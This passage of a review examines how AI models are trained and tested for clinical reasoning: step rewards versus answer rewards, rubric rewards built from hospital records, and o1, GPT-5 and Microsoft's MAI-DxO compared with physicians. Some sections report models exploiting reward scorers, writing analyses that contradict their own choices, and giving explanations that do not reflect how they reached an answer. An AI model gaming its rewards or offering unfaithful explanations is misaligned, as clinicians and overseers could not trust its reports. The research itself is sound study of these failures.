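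$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and all 16 have the correct format, each right response gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely. Every step in a right response gets the same credit, including any mistaken ones.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, which DeepSeek had not explicitly taught it to do.

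DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model in training learns to exploit the scorer, which developers must then keep retraining. All three problems apply to diagnosis. Two physicians might not agree on whether "consider the aorta" is one step or four, let alone whether it was the right step at that moment.

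DeepSeek also argued that human demonstrations carry people's biases and limit a model to human ways of reasoning. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics without copying human solutions after its initial training, but DeepSeek published no matched comparison, so it's unclear whether copying them would have held the model back. The company wrote that its failed attempts did not prove that step rewards can't work, and that process reward models were good at reranking.

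Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier for people to follow. Readable reasoning does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

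Another of DeepSeek's results favours copying steps. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-weight model to imitate solutions written by R1, and trained another, from the same base model, with large-scale reinforcement learning. The first scored 72.6% on the contest and the second 47.0%. Imitation can therefore work well when the steps come from a much stronger reasoner, but R1's written steps were complete enough to learn from, and physicians' notes are not.

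DeepSeek stressed that its method depends on a reliable way to check answers. A computer can check the answer to a contest problem, but checking the diagnosis of the man with chest pain requires a CT scan, which most patients like him never have.

### Step labels that come from answers

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a line of work that derives them from outcomes. In the best-known version, Math-Shepherd, a model starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times. The step's score depends on how many of the completions reach the right answer:

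$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{\text{completions that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions}}$$

Zheng and colleagues describe a later method, OmegaPRM, that finds the first error in a solution by repeatedly halving the steps left to search. For a 20-step solution, this takes about five checks instead of 20.

Although this method scores each step, as process-based supervision does, the only outside information in the scores is the answer key. Suppose a model writes that a tearing aorta releases troponin, then finishes the chest-pain case eight times, and seven of the completions end in "torn aorta". That false statement scores 0.88. If the model instead writes that heart attacks are far more common than torn aortas, perhaps two of the eight completions reach the right diagnosis, and this true statement scores 0.25. If the answer key were the emergency doctor's diagnosis, the scores would reverse,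 and every step towards a scan would count against the model.

The method gives a model feedback on which parts of a solution helped it reach the answer, which a single reward at the end cannot do. However, it can't distinguish a sound step from one that helped by luck.

Outside mathematics, developers may have little choice but to reward results. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when a model acts in the world, it is often unclear whether an action was correct, so developers must estimate this from the eventual result. A model can repeatedly rewrite its reasoning about a patient's record, but the record doesn't include results for tests that nobody ran.

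### Checking each claim by computer

Steps carry separate information only if someone checks them against something other than the final answer. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this in chess, using a method they call verifiable process supervision. It works as follows:

1. The developers fine-tune a model on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. For each candidate move, the text states such things as whether it takes a piece and how likely it is to win.
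2. The model then practises on chess puzzles. A program extracts each claim from its reasoning and compares it with the analysis of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine.
3. The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims, and gives more weight to the kinds of claim the model gets wrong most.

This is one of the fairest comparisons available. The control group started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same puzzles, but was rewarded only for its moves and for correct formatting. Training one of the models took about 610 seconds per update without the claim rewards and 630 with them. These times exclude the engine analysis, which the researchers had run beforehand.

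| Model and training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for moves | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
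| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewarded for moves | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rewarded for moves and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Both kinds of reward produced equally good moves. But when only moves earned rewards, the written analysis got worse as the play improved, and nearly 70% of the second model's moves contradicted its own estimates. A doctor would learn very little from such an analysis about whether to trust its conclusion. On primary-school mathematics, a smaller model scored about 76% with either reward, but 66% of its arithmetic was correct with answer rewards, compared with 91% with both.

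The study's design favors the method in two ways. The method trains the model on the same kinds of claim that the test measures. The scoring also counts an omitted estimate as an error of 100 points, so the control group's results may have worsened partly because the model left out analysis, not because it got the analysis wrong. The gain is still hard to dismiss, because three AI judges also preferred the method's explanations to those of an equally accurate model that had learned from moves alone.

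Kim and colleagues then replaced the chess engine with a source of rewards that medicine could copy more easily. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each piece of reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and used the ratings as rewards. A separate judge, GPT-4o, gave the resulting reasoning 2.2 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.4 for the version that learned from the engine. The model trained on ratings often wrote as if thinking out loud. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini "may reward" a self-questioning style as a sign of careful thought, whether or not the claims are correct. They based this explanation on reading the output, not on testing GPT-4o-mini, but it is worth taking seriously when developing medical systems.

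A program could check some medical claims, such as the man's age, his troponin level, and whether anyone had recorded his pulses. But medicine has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how likely a tear is, given those facts.

### When matching steps makes reasoning worse

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, also held the model, problems and training settings constant. They used a very small model, with half a billion weights, and primary-school mathematics problems. Their step reward was the fraction of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference.

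The model trained on steps alone answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for the model trained on answers alone. A model trained on both, with 90% of the weight on steps, scored 61.1%. With 10% of the weight on steps, the score was 49.3%, lower than with answers alone. The researchers attributed this to conflicting signals.

Kim's team found no such gain in accuracy. A weak model seldom earns a reward for a complete answer, so partial credit may help it more. Palandye and her co-authors also gave the step-trained model more information from the same number of problems, because its rewards drew on a full worked solution while the other model's drew on one number.

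They claim in their abstract that step rewards make reasoning sounder, but their results contradict this. On 45 problems they examined closely, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-trained model and 56% before any training. The mixture with 90% of the reward on steps did best, at 60%. The step reward checked whether each calculation appeared in the reference, not whether one followed from another, and the model learned to write long solutions that contradicted themselves. A medical reward that gave credit for each correct fact about a patient could have the same effect.

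Feedback on steps can also help after training. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had one model criticise another's work, either step by step or only on its final answer, and let the second model try again. Both conditions used the same critic and a similar amount of computing. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the second model scored 94.9% with step-by-step criticism, 86.4% with criticism of its answer only, and 92.8% with no criticism. These are single runs, and Chen reports the step method at whichever number of rounds gave the highest score. In another pairing, step-by-step criticism lowered a strong model's score on a mathematics contest from 90.2% to 80.0% at best.

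### Step rewards in medicine

Medical process reward models do different jobs. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes one that scores each line of a note a language model has drafted from a consultation, and the developers keep the best draft. In a note about a strained neck, a line saying the patient was started on ibuprofen and a neck brace scored 0.0067 because the draft had invented the treatment. The reward model checks whether a note matches the consultation, which is easier than checking whether the doctor was right.

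*BioPRM* (2026) cites Med-PRM, a 2025 system that extends step checking to medical tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe another, MedS³. Its developers started with about 8,000 human-selected examples, then expanded the set automatically by having the system explore many lines of reasoning and keep those that a rule could verify. Much of the resulting supervision therefore depends on answers that a rule can check, as in mathematics.

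### Rewards built from the rest of the hospital stay

Most decisions in a hospital have no single right answer. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, tried to build a reward for them from what happened next. They took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and cut each one at a random point. The model in training sees only what came before the cut, without the diagnosis codes. A second language model sees everything. It writes a question that the earlier part of the record should be enough to answer, a reference answer supported by later events, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. The reward is

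$$\frac{\text{points for all criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0.

A rubric for the man with chest pain might give 8 points for recommending a CT scan, 6 for naming a torn aorta and 6 for withholding blood thinners, and subtract 8 for starting them immediately. An answer that names the tear and recommends the scan but starts blood thinners would score (8 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 0.3. The rubric can penalise a dangerous plan even when the diagnosis is correct, which a single mark for the diagnosis can't do. It still grades the content of the answer rather than each step that led to it.

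The rubrics depend on the later record, but when the question is which procedure to do next, the evidence for the reference answer is what the hospital team actually did, which is an expert judgment rather than a patient outcome. Nagar's team tried to select good judgments by excluding every admission followed by death or readmission within two years. This removes many mistakes, but a system could have learned from those cases what a mistake looks like. If the man with chest pain had died after doctors treated him for a heart attack, his record would not be in the data. Survival also doesn't prove that the care was right, and patients who stay out of hospital for two years are probably healthier than most.

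The finished model, with 8 billion weights, scored 84.9% on 7,927 admissions it had not seen, while GPT-5 scored 77.8%. The test used the same kind of rubric and AI grader as the training and selected admissions in the same way, which gave the trained model an advantage. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and its largest lead was on completeness. On questions of diagnosis, it led by only 2.7 points.

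The reward also accounted for less than half of the improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the model from 75.3% to 78.0%. The rest of the gain came from merging, in which the developers blended the trained weights with the original model's.

Four physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model to GPT-5 in 85.6% of spine cases, while two family doctors showed no clear preference, choosing it in 48.0% of obesity cases. The surgeons valued exhaustive lists, but the family doctors thought exhaustive testing wasted resources, so a reward for completeness suits only some experts. The physicians also noticed that the model was too quick to infer an acute heart problem and recommend aggressive treatment such as clot-dissolving drugs, which would be dangerous for a man with a torn aorta.

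### Imitating explanations or earning rewards

Nagar and colleagues also compared imitation with reward, using the same starting models and cases. They trained one copy of each model to reproduce the reference reasoning and answers, and trained another by rewarding its own answers according to a rubric.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
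| Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length | 75.3% | 52.4% | 78.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, a smaller medical model | 27.0% | 52.9% | 63.4% |

Imitating the reference answers made the stronger model worse and the weaker one better, and training with rewards worked better than imitation for both. The researchers attribute the stronger model's decline to the shortness of the reference answers, which taught it to stop listing possibilities that earned credit under the rubric. The comparison therefore partly reflects answer length. Reward training also used more computing, because the model wrote several answers to each question and another model graded them all.

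A language model, not a physician, wrote the explanations after reading the rest of the patient's record. A direct test of copying experts would need physicians' own reasoning, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on that reasoning and another on confirmed diagnoses for the same patients.

The closest thing to such a test came from the partner hospital, a public hospital that has used CLR-voyance for more than six months. Before building CLR-voyance, Nagar's team trained models to imitate the hospital's notes. Those models captured the style of the notes but did poorly on the parts that need reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. That fits physicians' view that notes leave out much of their reasoning. CLR-voyance now drafts those parts in thousands of notes a day. Clinicians choose which sections it writes, and accept or edit each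 draft before saving it. The team reports how much the hospital uses the system, but not how often clinicians correct it or whether patients do better.

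## Language models tested against physicians

Developers can make a language model follow clinical steps without retraining it by describing the steps in its prompt (the instructions and examples it is given before a case). The model's knowledge stays the same, so comparing prompts is an easy way to test whether the steps themselves make it more accurate. Other researchers have tested models and physicians on the same cases, which measures how accurate the models are but doesn't explain their accuracy.

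### Physicians' strategies as instructions

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, compared prompts on two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took diagnostic questions from a set based on the US medical licensing exam and removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to name the disease itself. Every prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples. The ordinary prompt asked only for step-by-step deduction, and the other four each asked for a strategy that physicians use:

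- Differential diagnosis: list the possible conditions, then narrow them down.
- Intuitive reasoning: go straight from symptoms, signs and test results to a disease associated with them.
- Analytic reasoning: work out what has gone wrong in the body.
- Bayesian inference: start with how common a disease is and revise the probability after each finding.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5, correct answers | GPT-4, correct answers |
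|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 48% | 77% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Analytic reasoning | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian inference | 42% | 72% |

None of the prompting strategies significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy, but two of them, differential diagnosis and analytic reasoning, significantly reduced GPT-3.5's. On about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 was right 38% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt, a gap that chance could explain.

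Writing out some kind of reasoning seemed to help. GPT-3.5 scored only 31% when the prompt had no worked examples and did not ask for steps. While developing the prompts, Savage's team also got better results by encouraging step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps.

The Bayesian prompt copied the form of a physician's calculation more than its substance, so a model that imitated the prompt's two worked examples would learn to write percentages without calculating them. One example concerns a fat embolism, in which fat enters the blood after an injury or operation on a bone. The example starts with a probability of 0.05% and raises it to 5% because the patient has tiny red spots on her skin. That increase would be correct only if the spots were about 105 times as common in patients with a fat embolism as in similar patients without one, but the example gives no such figure. The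 other example assigns its final probability to the wrong disease.

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-4 did not benefit as a person might. It may reason differently from a physician, it may write a physician-style explanation for an answer it reached some other way, or it may already have been as accurate as the written information allowed. The third reason is unconvincing for the journal cases, because a later model did much better on cases from the same series.

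The explanations still gave clues to whether the answers were right. In a sample of 100 explanations, the researchers found false logic in 65% of those for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. If 78% of all answers were right, about half of the answers with faulty explanations would be wrong, compared with 11% of the rest. A doctor could therefore treat false logic as a warning, but couldn't assume an answer was right because its explanation had none.

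Other prompting experiments have had more favourable results. Wu, Chen and Chen (2023), in *Large Language Models Perform Diagnostic Reasoning*, had models question simulated patients and reported that two examples modelled on doctors' reasoning improved accuracy by 15% over standard prompting. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* also reports an improvement, on radiology quiz cases. Wu and colleagues' comparison does not separate the benefit of a doctor's steps from the benefit of writing any steps at all, a distinction Savage could test with an ordinary prompt.

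### OpenAI's o1 against hundreds of physicians

In April 2026, *Science* published a much larger comparison with physicians, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues. They ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, general-purpose models that reason at length before answering. Five experiments used an early version, o1-preview, and the sixth used the finished o1. Both models are now several generations old.

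The first experiment tested o1-preview on 143 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, which researchers have used to evaluate diagnostic programs since the 1950s. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 of the cases, it gave the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

The model might have read some of these cases during training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the model's success, though it may have helped a little.

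Brodeur and colleagues also asked the model which test to do next. Two physicians compared its choices with what the patients' own doctors had done, and judged them correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. This part of the experiment therefore measured agreement with experts' decisions.

Three other experiments compared o1-preview with physicians from earlier studies, who had their usual reference materials but no AI:

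| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, perfect scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 for attending physicians, 16 of 72 for residents |
| Deciding what to do next in 5 cases, median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing 6 unpublished cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

Attending physicians are fully trained doctors who supervise residents. The six unpublished cases come from the 1994 comparison of four diagnostic programs and were kept private so that nobody could learn the answers in advance. The model outscored physicians on these cases, but there were too few of them for the researchers to rule out chance. Its lead on the five management cases was too large to attribute to chance.

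Another experiment used five primary care cases in which 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. Overall, o1-preview's estimates were about as good as GPT-4's, and both models' estimates varied much less than the clinicians'. Goldberg's formulas had the same advantage of consistency over psychologists.

### Perfect notes and dangerous diagnoses

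The scores for written reasoning come from R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well someone documents their clinical reasoning. A high score therefore means the model wrote the kind of explanation physicians approve of. The o1-preview model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 attempts, so a developer who used R-IDEA as a training reward would get very little information about how to improve it.

In 18 of the same 20 cases, the researchers also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider as soon as a patient arrives. o1-preview's median response listed 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents listed. A quarter of its responses listed 62% or fewer.

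With only 16 to 18 responses from each group, the researchers could have missed a real advantage. But the contrast with the near-perfect scores for reasoning matters, because cannot-miss lists exist for conditions like a torn aorta. A hospital that wanted to know whether the model would consider a torn aorta in the man with chest pain would learn little from its scores for documentation.

### Real patients in an emergency department

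For the last experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They gave o1 and two attending physicians the text available at three points in each patient's visit, and asked for up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them. They usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a model.

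| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of lists that included the exact diagnosis or a very close one. At triage, o1's lists met this standard for 51 patients and the better physician's for 42. By admission, when the records contained more information, o1's lead over that physician had fallen to two patients.

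These records are better evidence than teaching cases because nobody had tidied them. But the comparison included only two doctors, both internists rather than emergency doctors, and the raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency doctors often care less about naming the disease than about deciding who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. For the man with chest pain, a list of diagnoses with a torn aorta in fifth place would count as a success, but his doctor might still give him blood thinners.

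### Microsoft's simulated panel

In the case conferences, o1-preview received facts that someone else had chosen to collect. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft, also tested how well models and physicians choose which facts to collect. It turned 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into a test in which the model or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn, they can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

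A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The researchers first had it reply "Not Available", but this gave away which lines of inquiry were wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that leaked the diagnosis. A third model marks the final answer. The estimated cost is the price of the tests, taken from a price list, plus $300 for each visit.

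Microsoft then built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which instructs a single language model to play five doctors. The last column below imagines how each role could contribute to the case of the man with chest pain:

| Role | Task | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Rank the three likeliest diagnoses and update their probabilities | Heart attack, then torn aorta, then a clot in the lung |
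| Dr. Test-Chooser | Pick up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses | A CT scan, since a second troponin test could be high in either of the first two |
| Dr. Challenger | Find evidence against the leading diagnosis | Sudden pain that spread to the back |
| Dr. Stewardship | Replace or veto expensive tests that add little | Compare the pulses in his arms before paying for anything |
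| Dr. Checklist | Check that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent | "CT angiogram of the chest" instead of "scan" |

After the roles debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis, and repeats the cycle when new findings arrive. This is close to the hypothetico-deductive method that researchers recorded in the 1970s, with the Dr. Challenger role added to guard against anchoring.

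### How much the panel adds

The 2025 version ran on OpenAI's o3. For the version that *Science* published in October 2026, the main tests used GPT-5. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives the accuracy and average cost per case for GPT-5 with and without the panel, which can be set beside the earlier results from Nori and colleagues:

| Model | Without the panel | With the panel | Gain in accuracy |
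|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 | 3.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 78.9%, $8,409 | 83.2%, $5,430 | 4.3 points |

With the panel, GPT-5 diagnosed about 13 more of the 304 cases correctly. The gain for o3 was not statistically significant. Physicians who could consult references were right in 36.1% of cases. The complete system led them by 47.1 points, and GPT-5 without the panel led them by 42.8.

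The panel did more to reduce the cost. It cut GPT-5's spending on tests by about 35%, although the physicians with references spent even less, at $4,725. With a budget that let it cancel tests after seeing their prices, MAI-DxO scored 80.9% at $2,241. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an even tighter budget produced 79.6% at $1,303. That is about the accuracy of GPT-5 alone, for less than a sixth of the cost.

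Accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the gain was statistically significant for every model Nori and colleagues tested except o3 and o4-mini. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, which seems to conflict with Savage's finding that physicians' strategies made GPT-3.5 worse. One difference is that Savage's models had all the facts from the start, while Microsoft's had to find them. A ranked list of hypotheses may be more useful for deciding what to ask than for interpreting answers already collected.

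Two cases illustrate how that could happen. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected that antibiotics had poisoned him, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. In the other case, GPT-5 without the panel attributed a patient's falls, weak legs and bleeding gums to a mixture of causes. With it, the model connected these symptoms with a past stomach operation and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

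These examples were chosen by the developers, so they don't show how often the debate led a model away from a correct idea. The control was also weak, because without the panel the models received only a short prompt telling them to order tests, ask questions and give a diagnosis. Some of the improvement may have come from longer instructions or from arguing over an answer, neither of which is specific to medicine. A fairer control would run the same model through a debate of equal length between roles with no clinical duties.

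Nori and colleagues got their highest score, 85.5% with o3, by running several panels independently and having another panel choose the best diagnosis. This resembles the second and third opinions that hospitals sometimes seek, but it is just as similar to averaging the judgments of Goldberg's 29 psychologists. The method cost $7,184 per case because every panel's tests counted towards the bill.

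### The physicians' side of the comparison

The 21 physicians in the 2025 study worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone and typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper. They could not use search engines, AI or other online sources, partly because the answers to the published cases were online. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

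EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians in the *Science* version scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. That difference of about 14 points is roughly three times what the panel added to GPT-5. The comparison is rough, but it fits the evidence that specific knowledge matters more than a general procedure.

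Neither version included specialists or teams, although a generalist would normally refer cases like these. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master all 304 cases. The main comparison is between a generalist working alone and a system with some knowledge of every specialty. This comparison is more relevant to a remote clinic than to a large hospital.

Microsoft also tested the system on 325 emergency department cases, which are closer to ordinary practice. Antipov reports that MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. He adds that all 15 researchers work for Microsoft and own shares in it.

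### Where the accuracy came from

Most of the models' advantage in these tests did not come from instructions to behave like clinicians. GPT-4 was about as accurate with an ordinary prompt as with any of the physicians' strategies, and GPT-5 beat the physicians by a wide margin without Microsoft's panel. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on the same 70 cases came from using a newer general-purpose model rather than a better description of how doctors think.

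Nori and colleagues attribute the models' success to knowledge that combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. Researchers had reached a similar conclusion about physicians. The models may also have learned clinicians' habits of reasoning from the textbooks and case reports in their training text. Prompting experiments can measure the effect of additional instructions, but they can't remove what a model already learned in training.

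GPT-5 is the newest model in these comparisons, and OpenAI has since released several more. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well as o1, so the scores here are probably lower than current models would get. It is harder to predict whether a panel would still help, because a stronger model makes fewer errors for the panel to correct but may also be better at playing the roles.

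### What written cases leave out

Written cases allow a fair comparison of two versions of a system because both receive the same facts, but they are less fair to physicians because they leave out what physicians would normally see and hear. Brodeur and colleagues cite examples such as how distressed a patient sounds and what medical images show, and say that existing models appear to reason less well about such material than about text.

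Even a real record contains only what a nurse or doctor noticed and chose to record. When o1 diagnosed patients from triage notes, it combined observations that people had made, much as Einhorn's formula did with biopsy slides. If nobody wrote that the man's pain began suddenly, the model might never suspect a problem with his aorta. In Microsoft's test, a model can ask questions, but the Gatekeeper answers clearly and in clinical language.

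The journal's cases are also limited because every patient has something seriously wrong. A system could score well on them by always suspecting a rare disease, and Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false alarms. In an emergency department, where torn aortas are so rare, false alarms would largely determine whether such a system was usable. The estimated costs don't account for false alarms either, because they leave out the risks and discomfort of the tests and the time patients spend waiting for results.

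Google has begun to move beyond written cases with its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). According to Nori and colleagues, earlier studies asked AMIE for ten possible diagnoses from complete case summaries and separately rated its conversations for qualities such as empathy. In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess published a feasibility study in which 98 patients typed their symptoms to AMIE from home and then attended a clinic. DoNews reports that a doctor supervised every conversation live, and that the clinic doctor could read the conversation or a summary before the visit. Unlike the Gatekeeper, these patients could misunderstand a question or forget to mention something important.

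## Audits of the reasoning behind AI answers

Most comparisons between language models and physicians have scored only the final answer or how well an explanation was written. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, found few studies of how the models reach their conclusions.

An explanation is unsound if its steps are false or don't support the conclusion, and unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. A model might diagnose a torn aorta in the man with chest pain because his record contains an order for a CT scan, but write that sudden pain spreading to the back suggests a tear. That explanation is sound, and a physician would approve of it, but it is unfaithful. Another model might use the false premise that a tearing aorta releases troponin, and state that premise in its explanation. Its explanation would be faithful but unsound. A physician can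 check soundness by reading the explanation, but checking faithfulness takes an experiment on the model.

### Right answers with flawed explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a version of GPT-4 that could read images 207 multiple-choice questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians, who could see the journal's answers and explanations, marked each of these three parts of the model's responses to questions in their specialty.

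The model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. Chance could explain the gap between the model's score and the physicians' score from memory. But 35.5% of the model's right answers came with a flaw in at least one part of the explanation. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that the two skin lesions in the picture had the same cause.

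A model can misread part of a picture and still pick the right answer, because it only has to choose the best of five options. The mistake could matter more outside the quiz, for example if a doctor used the model's description to decide where to take a tissue sample.

The 35.5% figure depends on who did the marking, because only one physician marked each question in the main analysis. When other physicians marked the 34 internal medicine questions, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.47 for the image descriptions to 0.70 for the reasoning. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not mark the physicians' own explanations, so the study does not show how often doctors give flawed explanations for right answers. The model is old, and current models may have a very different rate.

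Mostly sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, tested DeepSeek R1 on 100 exam questions and studied the seven it got wrong. In one, a patient's leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. The model recognised the likely cause, a clot linked to an irregular heartbeat, and the need to restore blood flow urgently. It then chose surgery and skipped the immediate next step, a drip of the blood thinner heparin. An examiner scoring each step would have approved most of this reasoning.

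Longer reasoning was more likely to end in a wrong answer, and Moëll and colleagues suggest treating responses under 5,000 characters as more trustworthy. Seven errors are too few to support a threshold, and hard questions probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes. The researchers also focused on the errors, so they don't report how many similar faults occurred in the reasoning behind the 93 right answers.

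### How a script concordance test works

Medical schools have a test for a narrower skill, which is revising a judgment when new information arrives. It takes its name, the script concordance test, from illness scripts. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe it as a test of how people interpret data in uncertain situations. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact, and the person taking the test rates how the fact affects the hypothesis. An invented question might look like this:

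- Case: a 60-year-old man has severe chest pain that began suddenly.
- Hypothesis: he has a torn aorta.
- New fact: his blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right.
- Rating: from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

A panel of experts answers the same question, and the most popular rating earns full marks. Under the usual scoring rule, every other rating earns

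$$\frac{\text{experts who chose that rating}}{\text{experts who chose the most popular rating}}$$

If six of ten experts choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0, an answer of +2 scores 1, an answer of +1 scores 0.5, and an answer of 0 scores 0.17. Negative ratings score nothing. The score therefore reflects some of the experts' disagreement.

### How language models scored

Liam McCoy and colleagues used this format to build SCT-Bench, a set of 750 questions from 10 international collections. They tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists the scores of five of the models:

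| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or outscored students on several of the collections but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. o1-preview's score is striking because the model had earned nearly perfect marks for its written clinical reasoning. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier report by the same researchers, also found that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length.

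The models chose extreme ratings too often and had trouble recognising when a fact should change nothing. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that they tried to justify irrelevant details that experienced clinicians would ignore. If the new fact about the man were a cataract operation, a model might cite the fact that some inherited disorders affect both the eyes and the aorta, which barely changes the odds for a man of 60.

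PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible. The scores are weak evidence for this, because o3 also had such training and scored highest, and because the models differ in many other ways.

### When the model disagrees with the panel

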